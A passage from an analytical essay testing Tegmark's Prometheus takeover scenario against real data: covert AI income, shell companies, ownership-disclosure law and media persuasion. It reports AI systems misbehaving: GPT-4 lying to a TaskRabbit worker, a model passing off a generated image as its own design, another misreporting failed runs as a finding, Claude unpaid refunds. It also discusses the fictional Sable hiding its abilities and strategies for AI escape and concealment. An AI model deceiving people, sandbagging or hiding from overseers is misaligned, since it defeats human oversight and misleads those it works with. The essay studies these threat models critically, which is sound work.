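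The Omegas would have reached the limit of the real market sooner. In 2018 Djellel Difallah and colleagues estimated that Mechanical Turk had more than 100,000 workers, with more than 2,000 active at any one time. Kotaro Hara and colleagues found that year that the median worker earned about $2 an hour and that only 4% earned more than $7.25. Even if 5,000 people worked around the clock for an average of $5 an hour, they would earn a total of $600,000 a day. The Omegas' $1 million a day is therefore probably more than the whole market paid out, and they can do only half the jobs.

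The accounts would also be easy to spot. Each of 5,000 accounts would have to earn $200 a day to make $1 million in total, which would take more than 27 hours of work at $7.25 an hour. Amazon is well placed to notice because it sells the Omegas computing and runs the marketplace that pays them.

People using false names have earned as much as the first stage of the Omegas' plan requires, though they did better-paid work and failed to keep it secret. North Korean computer specialists take remote jobs at foreign companies using borrowed or invented identities. In 2024 a United Nations panel estimated their earnings at $250 million to $600 million a year, or about $0.7 million to $1.6 million a day. The US government had publicly warned employers about them in 2022, but the workers carried on.

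### Games and films

Once they have exhausted piecework, the Omegas first consider computer games. They expect Prometheus to make a game in a day, using $1 million of computing, and to sell $250 million worth of it in a week. Their money would double eight times in eight days, growing about 3% an hour. A security specialist on the team talks them out of it. The piecework programs run inside a sealed, simulated computer that might, for example, let in one sound file and let out one transcript. A game needs full use of the player's own machine, and Prometheus could hide a means of escape in code that nobody fully understands. The same worry rules out all other software, a market worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The Omegas give up this income because they don't trust Prometheus, a constraint that an escaped AI working for itself would not face.

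They choose films because customers only watch them, and animation so that nobody asks who the actors are. The first film costs most of a day's piecework profit. The following Friday they open a website with three series. The first episode of each is free, and the rest cost 49 cents each. Revenue reaches $10 million a day within a month, overtakes Netflix's after two months and passes $100 million a day after three.

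Growth has slowed by then, from doubling every eight hours at the start to doubling every 18 days as earnings go from $10 million to $100 million a day in two months, even though Prometheus is far more capable. It can produce new episodes every day, but people still have to hear about a series, like it and find time to watch it. At 49 cents an episode, earning $100 million a day requires selling about 204 million episodes a day. Netflix's most popular film, the animated *KPop Demon Hunters*, took three months in 2025 to reach about 325 million views.

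A hundred million dollars a day is $36.5 billion a year, about three times Netflix's revenue in the year Tegmark's book came out. In 2026 an AI company can earn that openly. The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, or about $109 million a day, and Fortune reported in December that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) had described the leading companies' revenue growth in 2025 as historically fast. But OpenAI's revenue almost tripled in a year, which is much slower than the Omegas' film revenue, which grows tenfold in two months.

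Profits differ even more. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in that quarter, so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in, while the Omegas took in about $2 for every dollar they spent. Much of an AI company's spending goes on developing the next model, which Prometheus does for the Omegas at almost no cost.

### Living off the company that built it

An AI that runs on its maker's computers can put off earning money. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine a company called Galvanic that trains an AI called Sable. AI in Context, a video channel that retold the story, collected passages from the book in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Early on, Sable thinks for sixteen hours on 200,000 specialised AI chips. At $2 per chip per hour, this would cost an outsider $6.4 million,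 about a week of the Omegas' piecework profit. Galvanic pays for it, thinking that Sable is working on mathematics problems.

Sable has to avoid its own maker's notice, so it solves a few of the problems but withholds a proof of the famous Riemann hypothesis because that would earn it "more attention than it wants." The Omegas also hold back, by avoiding realistic human actors. In both stories the AI could do far more than it shows, and its income or free computing depends on looking only moderately impressive. How impressive it can safely look changes over time, and now that AI has openly solved a Millennium Prize problem, another famous proof would arouse less suspicion than it would have when the book came out.

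### Paid work that AI can do today

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* comes closest to measuring whether a real AI could earn money as Prometheus does. It consists of 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three reviewers compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The index leaves out work that involves dealing directly with the client.

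When the index appeared in October 2025, the best AI passed 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026, according to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed 15.8%. The testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project and the other models up to $50. All the projects together had cost $143,991, or $600 each on average, which allows a rough estimate of what each model would have earned if clients had paid only for work that passed:

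| Model | Projects passed | Income at $600 each | Computing limit for all 240 | Income per dollar of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 38 | $22,800 | $36,000 | $0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $1.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | $9,000 | $12,000 | $0.75 |

The true returns could be higher, since many projects presumably cost less than the limit, or lower, if the models passed mostly low-paying projects. Either way, the returns were probably closer to breaking even than to the Omegas' $2 per dollar. A freelancer who failed five out of six projects would also soon lose their clients.

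Prometheus avoids this by taking only the kinds of job it can do. A real AI could try the same, but it would have to recognise which of its work is good enough, and the Center for AI Safety found AI poor at that. When the Center built an AI judge to replace its human reviewers, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while humans passed 6.25%. For one project, GPT-5.5 was supposed to submit a picture of its own 3D design of a bathroom, but it submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead. A client who let an AI check the work might well pay for bad work, so an AI might earn more than these scores imply.

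One of the projects is a 60-second cartoon advertising a tree-care company. Fable 5's version was smoother than earlier models' versions, but the Center for AI Safety says no client would accept it as finished work. By contrast, the fictional Prometheus makes a feature film on its third day.

Even a high score on the index would leave some doubt about whether AI could earn a living unaided. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the index's projects are too self-contained to show that AI could take over a whole profession. Their employer, the research group Epoch AI, has since tested models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the first round gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to employees, and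 a score of 100% meant that it could safely hand the task over to the model.

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the top score of 65% in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). The paper still counts that score as failure, because a human has to find and fix every mistake. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models under test. About three weeks later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 at 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 65%. None of the six models in that round met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

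Epoch had dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that work. This makes it harder for an AI to earn money in secret, because customers have little reason to pay a stranger for a job that a publicly available AI can do reliably.

### Shops run by AI

Running a business also means finding customers and not letting them cheat you. In 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model called Claudius run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Claudius was good at finding suppliers for odd requests, but employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes for a fraction of their cost, and it lost money. Anthropic wrote that it "would not hire Claudius." In a second phase, with newer models and better software for tracking customers, the shop had few loss-making weeks and expanded to New York and London.

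The Decoder's article *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that legal trouble and manipulation remained problems. For instance, Claudius was willing to sign a contract for onions at a price fixed months ahead, until somebody mentioned that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures.

Andon Labs, the startup that ran the shop with Anthropic, also has a simulated version called Vending-Bench, in which an AI starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a year. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 ended with about $8,000 on average, partly by promising customers refunds that it never paid. Its money doubled about four times in the year, while the Omegas double theirs three times in a day. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could reach about $63,000.

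Andon Labs opened a real shop in San Francisco in April 2026 with an AI called Luna as manager. According to Komando.com's *World's first AI store manager* (2026), Luna had $100,000 and used it to sign a lease, bargain with suppliers and hire staff. In August it dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written. By September the shop was losing money fast and had hardly any customers, according to *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (Slashdot, 2026), which summarises an SFGATE report. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no purpose in the shop except marketing for Andon Labs.

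A Stockholm café run by an AI called Mona is doing no better. Tuutti (2026) found in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days the AI costs at least as much to run as the café takes in.

These tests are harsh in one respect, because everyone knows that an AI is in charge and some people come to trick it. An AI earning money in secret would avoid that problem, and would be unlikely to choose a café as its business. But it would also have to do without publicity, which has earned AI more money than running shops has. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot with an account on the social network X. A stranger then created a cryptocurrency based on the chatbot's jokes, and the chatbot promoted it. People bought the coins because an AI was involved,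 and their total value briefly passed $1 billion.

### Theft

An AI willing to break the law could make money without customers. In *AI Can Steal Crypto Now* (2025), the financial columnist Matt Levine joked that if a science-fiction AI were asked how to make money, it should answer that it would steal everyone's cryptocurrency. He was writing about SCONE-bench, a test in which researchers let AI models attack simulated copies of the programs that hold cryptocurrency, so no one could lose anything. When the models searched 2,849 recently released programs with no known flaws, they found two they could have robbed, for a total of $3,694. The computing for one of the models, GPT-5, cost $3,476, so the profit would have been about 6%.

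Thieves can take far larger sums at once. In late October 2026, they stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The Omegas' film business, at $100 million a day, would need 63 days to take in that much. The analysis firm Chainalysis put all cryptocurrency thefts in 2025 at about $3.4 billion. One of Binance's AI tools played a part in the Binance theft, but the thieves were human, and there is no sign that an AI planned it.

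Binance noticed the loss, and within weeks the FBI publicly blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in November. The FBI had blamed North Korea within five days of the theft of $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025. Large thefts are hard to hide because the victim knows what is missing. Most cryptocurrencies also record every payment in a public ledger, so investigators can follow the money even when they can't recover it. The Omegas' customers, by contrast, get what they paid for and have no reason to complain.

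North Korea can live with being blamed, since it is already under heavy sanctions. A group trying to rule in secret would have hundreds of investigators looking for it, and could hardly invest the stolen money in film studios and data centres while they were tracing it. The group might avoid this by getting investigators to blame somebody else. It might also steal many small sums, which would attract less attention, but its funds would then grow slowly, which theft was supposed to prevent. Theft therefore seems more useful for raising the starting sum, which is only about $15,000 on Tegmark's figures, than for the billions that come later.

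### Keeping the margin when everyone sells AI

The Omegas profit by charging human prices for work that a machine does. Customers pay what a person would charge because nobody else offers anything cheaper. Once other companies sell similar AI, customers can buy it themselves. Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues found in 2023 that ChatGPT labelled texts more accurately than Mechanical Turk workers did, at about a thirtieth of the cost. In the same year, Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33 to 46% of the workers who took a summarising job on the site had used a language model for it. Those workers were making money the way the Omegas do, but their customers could have used a language model directly.

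Prices on Upwork are under similar pressure. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study of 2.26 million contracts that Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA published in June 2026. Demand for the types of work most exposed to language models fell by about 7% after ChatGPT appeared. Freelancers' education, experience and ratings became less predictive of who got hired, and their hourly rates became more predictive. 虎嗅网's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese article on the freelance market, reports that Upwork's contracts for generative AI and creative production grew by 90% in a year while average income per contract fell by 13%.

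The decline isn't universal. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. That helps people who can manage a complicated project from start to finish, but it does little for an earner who relies on thousands of small anonymous jobs.

Thin margins alone wouldn't stop the Omegas from growing. If each dollar spent on computing returned $1.10 instead of $2 after eight hours, their money would still double in about two and a half days. Thin margins would hurt them once the market was full, because spending $1 million a day on computing would then yield a profit of $100,000 instead of $1 million, however cleverly they reinvested.

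Finance has the best examples of people using machines to make money in secret for years. Renaissance Technologies, an American investment firm, used computers to find patterns in prices, and its Medallion fund earned about 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018. The firm kept its methods secret for decades, but it also limited the fund to around $10 billion and paid out the profits, because larger trades would have moved prices and reduced returns. Firms with less distinctive methods did worse. The consultancy Tabb Group estimated that high-speed traders' revenue from American shares fell from $7.2 billion in 2009 to under $1 billion by 2017, as competitors bought the same fast equipment.

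Competition helps a company hide its use of AI. The Omegas have no competitors, so their margins are huge, but the success of their films makes people speculate that the company has a powerful AI. In response, the Omegas have to hire human screenwriters and run a disinformation campaign. If many studios used AI, cheap, plentiful animation would need no explanation. A later imitator in that market would attract less suspicion but have smaller margins.

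A hidden earner could avoid this by looking like an ordinary AI company with slightly low prices, while hiding how low its costs are. If rivals spend $1 on a job and charge about that, an earner who can do it for 10 cents could charge 95 cents and keep 85. Such an advantage is plausible because AI is getting cheaper so quickly. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, notes that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology, and Epoch AI estimates the fall at about 13-fold a year. If the earner's costs fell at the same rate but three months ahead of its rivals', they would be a little over half of its rivals' costs. At its rivals' prices, each dollar of computing would bring in about $1.90, close to what the Omegas made on their first night.

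## Front companies and people who do not know whom they serve

A secret moneymaking operation still needs people to sign its contracts, rent its offices and open its bank accounts, however well it disguises its costs. Tegmark's Omegas are a small team inside a company, so they need thousands of other people to do this work, and almost none of those people can know about the team's AI, Prometheus.

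### The Omegas' corporate network

The film company has no public link to the Omegas. Its official story is that it buys most of its series from independent producers in poorer parts of the world. The Omegas place these supposed producers in towns such as Tiruchchirappalli in southern India and Yakutsk in eastern Siberia, expecting that few journalists will go and look. They do the advertising and start the recruiting themselves, because they don't trust Prometheus with either. In the text that Nautilus printed, the people who end up working for them without knowing it include:

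| People | Their work | What they think is going on |
|---|---|---|
| Staff in Tiruchchirappalli and Yakutsk | Marketing and administration | The production team is at another site |
| Screenwriters around the world | Developing new series | Other subcontractors do most of the work |
| Data centre crews | Building and running solar-powered computing sites | They run an ordinary cloud business, with a sales team somewhere else |
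| Scientists and engineers | Testing and building new hardware | Researchers at other sites wrote the reports they work from |

Everyone in the table has a real salary and a plausible local employer, and any work they can't see is supposedly happening at another site. Few of them have to lie. Their ignorance is fairly normal, since a subcontractor's employees often know little about what the other subcontractors do.

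The deception lasts only as long as people at different sites don't ask each other who wrote the reports, and the engineers are the most likely to ask. If there were only two research sites, each believing that the other had written the reports, one phone call would expose it. With ten sites, an engineer who hears "it wasn't us" can assume that one of the other eight did the work. But ten sites form 45 pairs that might talk, and scientists usually want to meet whoever made a discovery. Tegmark doesn't explain how the Omegas prevent these conversations. They could ban contact between sites to protect trade secrets, which would not seem strange in a technology company.

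Companies often hide that they are building a data centre. In 2018 the town of Midlothian in Texas negotiated tax breaks with Sharka LLC, a company owned by Google. Meta has used companies such as Siculus and Laidley in the same way. Some local officials usually know who the real owner is but have signed confidentiality agreements, and the owner announces itself once the deal is done. The Omegas never announce themselves, and they would have more trouble hiding a site's capacity than its ownership, because outside researchers now estimate the capacity of large data centres from satellite images and building permits.

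Within about two years the Omegas also control start-ups all over the world. A South Korean one sells a better battery, a Finnish one sells cheap solar panels, and a Boston one is testing a weight-loss drug. Few of these companies are publicly traded. They say this is because shareholders would object to their spending on community projects, but staying private also lets them avoid most of the disclosures required of listed companies. A team of lawyers hides the ownership behind a series of intermediaries, and proxies file the patents. Those lawyers must know far more than the engineers do, so they are an exception to the rule that nobody outside the Omegas sees the whole operation.

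### Thornhill's typists and the Daemon

In the American television series *Person of Interest* (2011–2016), an AI sets up a front company for itself. The AI, called the Machine, is a surveillance system that predicts violent crimes. Its creator, Harold Finch, programmed it to delete its memories every midnight. According to Person of Interest Wiki's *Ernest Thornhill*, the Machine invents a chief executive of that name and opens a bank account for him with one cent, which grows to $20 million within a day. It uses the money to set up a data entry firm. The Machine prints out its memories each night, and the staff type them back in the next day.

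The typists handle the secret itself, so dividing up the work doesn't protect it. The only protection is that the pages look like gibberish. They are in Base64, a common way of writing computer data as letters and digits. Base64 isn't a cipher, and many programmers would recognise it at a glance. The method would also be very slow. A hundred people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours could restore about 7 megabytes, the size of a photograph or two.

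Finch later suspects that the Machine created a second company, Thornhill Utilities, to make and install the computers it moves itself onto. The company disguised them as equipment for smoothing the current in power lines. Thornhill resembles the Omegas' data centres more closely, because its installers do real work and have no reason to open the boxes they install.

In Daniel Suarez's novel *Daemon* (2006), a program left by the dead game designer Matthew Sobol activates when it detects his obituary. It secretly takes over hundreds of existing companies, rather than founding new ones, and uses their money and computers to recruit people. In the sequel, *Freedom™* (2010), many companies have given in because they fear the program will destroy them. Their managers know what they are obeying and keep quiet, and the program's recruits also know whom they serve. The government knows about the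 program too, but tries to execute a detective for supposedly inventing it as a hoax. The program secretly saves him.

The program can gain control of a company faster by frightening its executives than by working through intermediaries, but any of those executives could inform on it. A Finnish engineer who thinks she works for an independent solar company couldn't, because she doesn't know the program is involved.

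### How easily people obtain an anonymous company

Both the Omegas and the Machine need companies that investigators can't trace to them. In legal terms, they are hiding the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls a company, whatever name is on the register. Transparency International EU's *European Union's regulatory legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026) sets out the two tests in EU law, which are whether a person holds at least 25% of the shares, votes or similar rights, directly or through other companies, and whether a person can impose decisions on the company by any other means. Authorities and banks are supposed to apply both, so a secret controller who owns no shares still counts as a beneficial owner.

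International rules require firms that set up companies for clients to establish who those clients are. *Global Shell Games*, by the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman, describes the best-known test of how these rules work in practice. Their team posed as 21 invented consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 of these firms in 182 countries. Each consultant wanted a company, mentioned tax and confidentiality, and asked what identity documents the firm needed. The researchers counted a firm as fully compliant if it asked for a certified copy of a photo identity document.

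In nearly half of the replies (48%), firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% they did not ask for any. Many firms never answered, mostly because they ignored even harmless enquiries, so only 8.4% of all emails in the international sample, or one in 12, led to an offer with no questions asked. At that rate, a group that wanted 100 anonymous companies would have to send about 1,200 emails.

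The researchers varied the emails at random to see what would make firms more careful. In some emails, the consultant came from a country with a reputation for corruption and claimed to work in government procurement. Fewer firms answered these emails, but those that did were no stricter. Reminding firms of the rules made no difference, and offering extra money for secrecy made them less likely to ask for certified documents. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. In a separate sample of 1,722 American firms, ten met the international standard.

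The team repeated the exercise in 2020 and 2021 with a larger pool of firms, after a decade in which governments tightened the rules. In *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (2022), Findley, Gullo and colleagues found no clear improvement in their initial results and thought compliance might even have declined. The team also approached banks this time, because a company is of limited use without a bank account. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) reports that banks also kept accepting customers who might pose a high risk of financial crime.

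This is good evidence for Tegmark's assumption, with two reservations. The researchers collected offers but did not complete purchases, so some firms might have asked for documents later. The experiment also tested whether firms would accept an anonymous customer, whereas the Omegas could use proxies with real passports. Even a firm that followed every rule would then have a genuine document on file for the wrong person.

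### Disclosure law in late 2026

The United States has largely given up on a national register of company owners. The Corporate Transparency Act, passed in 2021, required about 32 million companies to tell the Treasury who owned them from 2024. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted all domestic companies, which left about 20,000 foreign ones, as Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz explain in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. The Treasury made the exemption permanent in August 2026 and said it would delete what Americans had already reported (*FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026). It described the change as relief for law-abiding small businesses and said it did not compromise national security.

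Twenty-one attorneys general, from 20 states and the District of Columbia, sued in October over FinCEN's ownership reporting rule. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026), 99.9% of businesses are exempt, and the records due for deletion might contain evidence of unsolved crimes. The case is in a federal court in Oregon, and the states also argue that the deletion would break federal record-keeping rules, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*. American banks must still ask who owns a company when it opens an account, but Bisanz and colleagues note that the Treasury has to revise that rule too.

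European governments still collect the information but let fewer people see it. From 2018 EU law gave everybody access to the registers, until the Court of Justice of the European Union struck this down in November 2022 for violating privacy. A new directive gives access to people with a "legitimate interest" in fighting money laundering, such as journalists and campaign groups. Member states were supposed to have the detailed access rules in place by July 2026. In September the European Commission sent formal notices to 18 of the 27 for missing that deadline or failing to report what they had done. *Two months on* (Abbott Pugh, 2026) found that only Austria had moved from a law to working access by late November. Also in September, the court extended its reasoning to shareholders in its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-798/24* (2026), which bars states from putting shareholders' personal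 data online for anyone to download without conditions.

Kyckr's *Beneficial Ownership Registers in the EU* reports that in July and August 2026 a person outside the EU could access only 12 of the 27 registers. Kyckr sells access to ownership data, so it stands to gain if the registers are hard to use, but it gives details for each country.

Police and banks can still consult the registers, so the restrictions mainly affect outsiders, who sometimes notice things that officials miss. Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026) gives an example from 2018, when the organisation's Czech branch used Slovakia's public register to show that the Czech prime minister was the sole beneficiary of a large agricultural company.

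American law would make it about as easy for the Omegas to hide their ownership of companies now as in 2017, when Tegmark published the story, because domestic companies again don't have to report their owners to a national register. Hiding it will become harder in the EU in July 2027, when companies from outside the EU will have to register their beneficial owners before they buy land there, including a site for a data centre. The Omegas could still register a false name, which would work until somebody checked it, but one more person would have to commit a crime for them.

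### A company with no human behind it

An AI acting for itself, like the Machine, has no true owner to put on a form. EU law defines a beneficial owner as a natural person, meaning a human, so an AI can't be one even if it fully controls a company. When banks can't identify a customer's owner, they record that and identify the senior managers instead. They also do this for ordinary companies with many small shareholders, so listing the managers would not reveal the AI.

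The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that an AI could control a company that has no human owners. *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2017) starts from two premises: a company is a legal person, and an agreement can determine what it does. That agreement could require the company to do whatever a certain program decides. Bayern uses the American limited liability company, or LLC, whose owners are called members and can write most of its rules. If the last member leaves and the company continues to exist, the program can in effect own property and sign contracts through a company that nobody owns.

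LoPucki (2018) accepts the argument in *Algorithmic Entities* and finds it alarming. LoPucki expects companies controlled by a program to do best in crime and terrorism, where they have the greatest advantage over companies controlled by humans. They could move to another jurisdiction if one tried to regulate them, and governments that compete for company registrations have little reason to be strict. Governments also often don't know who controls a company, so they can't tell whether a human does.

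The lawyer Matthew Scherer doubted that courts would accept a permanently ownerless company. Under the model law that many American states have adopted, an LLC must dissolve after 90 days without a member, and Scherer thought legislators plainly meant LLCs to have owners. Bayern regards the 90-day rule as a default that founders can change in their agreement. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, Bayern (2019) also replies to the broader objection that judges would find a way to stop the scheme, out of fear of robots or because they think the law exists to serve humans. No court seems to have settled the matter, so building a business empire on Bayern's reading would be risky.

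Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that stop courts from treating an AI as a person, along with animals or features of the natural environment. These laws don't obviously affect Bayern's scheme, in which the AI directs a company that is itself the legal person. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 comes closer to affecting it, because the bill would also bar AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors.

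Arbel (2026) proposes bringing such companies into the open. Humans would own an "A-corp" run by AIs, so each action would lead back to a human owner. The A-corp would hold the computing power its AIs need, giving them a reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. The company should then respond to the threat of damages much as an ordinary firm does.

Patents pose a similar problem for an AI without human helpers. American and British courts have ruled that an inventor must be human, so the Omegas' proxies have to name people who didn't invent anything, and naming a false inventor can invalidate a patent. A competitor could discover this without suspecting AI, because anyone trying to break a patent has a good reason to question the named inventor under oath.

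A hidden AI probably has little need for an ownerless company. It would be simpler to hire a human director who believes the investor is a rich person who values privacy.

### False workers and false employers

Thornhill has to pass as human only on paper and in messages. North Korea's remote workers, whose earnings matched the first stage of the Omegas' plan, have to get through job interviews and then do the job for months. United Nations investigators estimate that there are thousands of these workers.

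Christina Chapman kept rows of company laptops running in her Arizona home so that workers abroad would seem to be in the United States. Prosecutors said the scheme used 68 stolen identities, placed people at more than 300 companies and brought in over $17 million. In July 2025 a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. A month earlier, the authorities announced searches of 29 suspected "laptop farms" in 16 states.

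Employers and investigators have caught these workers in several ways. The security training company KnowBe4 hired one in 2024 after four video interviews and a background check, and noticed only when his laptop began loading malicious software. Amazon caught another because his keystrokes arrived slightly later than they would have from inside the country. In Chapman's case, the tax authorities had records of income for people who had never done the work. None of these clues came from the quality of the work, and workers who hid carefully are presumably missing from the statistics.

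The Omegas have the opposite problem, since their workers are real and the employer is fake. This deception should be easier, because employers check applicants much more thoroughly than applicants check employers. The hacking group FIN7 tried it with Bastion Secure, a fake computer security firm that recruited specialists through ordinary job advertisements. Researchers exposed the firm in 2021 after one recruit got access to a client's network without paperwork showing that the client had agreed to a test. The cover story was adequate, but the task revealed what kind of employer it was. The Omegas' employees make films and batteries, work that would not expose their employer in this way.

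The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought the Swiss firm Crypto AG in 1970 and used it to sell weakened encryption machines to more than 100 governments. The Germans left in the 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018. Most of the staff thought they worked for an independent Swiss manufacturer. A few engineers noticed that the ciphers were weaker than they needed to be, and some complained, but the weak ciphers didn't reveal who owned the company.

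### AI agents as employers

AI systems have begun to hire people too. Luna, the AI manager of the San Francisco shop, hired staff in 2026, but they know it is an AI, and Andon Labs is their legal employer. In February 2026 a website called RentAHuman opened, where AI agents can offer people money for errands and other physical tasks. A Wired reporter who signed up earned nothing in two days and found that most of the jobs were publicity for AI start-ups, offered by agents acting for people with something to sell.

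An AI has also lied to a worker about what it was. In a test before GPT-4's release in 2023, researchers had the model ask a worker on the site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle of the kind websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The model replied that it had poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle. The model had human help with parts of the task, and getting one puzzle solved is far less than employing a staff.

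AI has therefore hired people, openly and on a small scale. Nobody has found an AI that founded a company and hid its role from the staff for months. The hardest part of that may be the ordinary duties of an employer. Staff would gossip about an employer that never appears in person and forgets its own rules, as Luna did.

### Why size makes it harder

People already do most of what the Omegas do at this stage of the story, though on a much smaller scale. They set up anonymous companies, build data centres under other names and run firms whose staff don't know the owner. Sharman (2014), in a blog post on *Global Shell Games*, cites a study of 213 large corruption cases, 150 of which involved shell companies or trusts that laundered a total of $56.4 billion. The Omegas' film business takes in $100 million a day, so it would reach that total in about a year and a half.

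Tax would be the first problem. Suppose the film company pays 40% of its revenue to 50 fake suppliers with 30 office staff each. The suppliers would take in $14.6 billion a year with 1,500 employees, or almost $10 million per employee, about three times Netflix's figure. Many countries require multinational groups with revenue above €750 million to report their profits, taxes and staff country by country, and the film company would pass that threshold in under two weeks. Tax officials use these reports to look for large profits in places with few staff. The Omegas could easily afford to pay their taxes in full and hire more people to make the figures look normal. Officials might then have no extra tax to collect, but they would still have the unusual figures.

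Auditors have a poor record of catching fronts. The German payments company Wirecard claimed that much of its profit came from partner firms in Asia, and its auditors approved the accounts for about a decade. In 2019 a Financial Times reporter visited the address of one partner in the Philippines and found the home of a retired seaman and his family. Wirecard collapsed in 2020, when €1.9 billion turned out not to exist. The Omegas' money does exist, so an auditor who asks the bank to confirm it will get confirmation. But Tegmark's assumption that journalists won't visit a remote supplier looks doubtful for a company that is overtaking Netflix. Wirecard's critics included investors who stood to gain if its shares fell, and the Omegas' rivals would have at least as strong a motive to investigate the supplier in Tiruchchirappalli.

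Banks monitor payments as well as checking new customers, and their software flags changes like a supplier's income growing tenfold in two months. Yakutsk has also become a bad choice since Tegmark wrote the story, because the sanctions Western governments imposed after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 make a large payment to an unknown Russian company likely to draw scrutiny.

Competition authorities would probably cause the Omegas relatively little trouble. In the United States, companies generally have to report takeovers worth more than about $134 million and name the ultimate parent of each side. But the Omegas mostly start new companies, and a company that grows without buying others has no takeovers to report. They would face this review mainly when they bought existing companies, such as television channels.

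A very large network also needs somebody to keep track of it. In 2016 the Panama Papers leak exposed more than 214,000 offshore entities because a single law firm had the files on all of them. The Omegas' lawyers would hold similar files. If Prometheus did the legal planning and kept the only complete list, no law firm could leak the whole network, though each local agent would still have a file on a small part of it. But investigators often identify a hidden owner from what he buys. The son of Equatorial Guinea's president, for example, held a $35 million house in Malibu through Californian shell companies, as Findley and colleagues describe. The Omegas put their profits back into computers and factories, and an AI has even less use for luxuries, so investigators would have fewer such purchases to trace.

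## Gaining trust and changing opinion through media

Hidden ownership gives the Omegas factories and patents, but they also want to decide who governs, and for that they need voters' support. In Tegmark's story, they start building trust within a year of the launch, long before they try to convince anyone of anything specific.

### Journalism first, persuasion later

The Omegas use money from their film business to run news channels all over the world at a deliberate loss. The channels are free to watch and carry no advertising, and the Omegas present them as a public service. They pay reporters very well, cover local affairs thoroughly and expose real scandals. They can afford this because 100,000 journalists at $200,000 each, including expenses, would cost $20 billion a year, a little over half of what the films bring in.

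The channels also pay members of the public for stories and are usually the first to report them. In many cases, Prometheus has found the story by monitoring the internet, and the channel credits it to a citizen journalist. Tegmark doesn't explain how Prometheus can monitor the internet in real time without being connected to it.

In bitterly divided countries, the Omegas run a channel for each political camp, under what appear to be different owners. Where they can, they use proxies to buy the channels each camp already watches, then remove the advertising and add their own material. Where a government censors the news, they at first comply, under the internal slogan "The truth, nothing but the truth, but maybe not the whole truth." Competitors can't make money against a better, free product, so many sell, usually to a consortium the Omegas control.

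About two years after the launch, when most people trust the channels, the Omegas begin their main effort to change opinion. In the version that Nautilus printed, the channels cover old enemies more gently, with touching stories about people on the other side and investigations of those who profit from the conflict. To build support for nuclear disarmament, the Omegas show feature films about accidental war and documentaries on what a nuclear winter would do to each country, and they give airtime to scientists who favour disarmament.

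In the free online courses, Prometheus arranges videos into "persuasion sequences". Each video shifts viewers' opinions a little and makes them want to watch another that is likely to shift them again. For example, two hostile countries might each get a documentary that takes a more balanced view of their conflict, with no visible link between the films. All this builds support for a programme of seven slogans and for candidates Prometheus has chosen.

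The reports seem to be mostly true. The Omegas lie about who owns the channels and what the channels are for, but otherwise they influence opinion by choosing what to cover.

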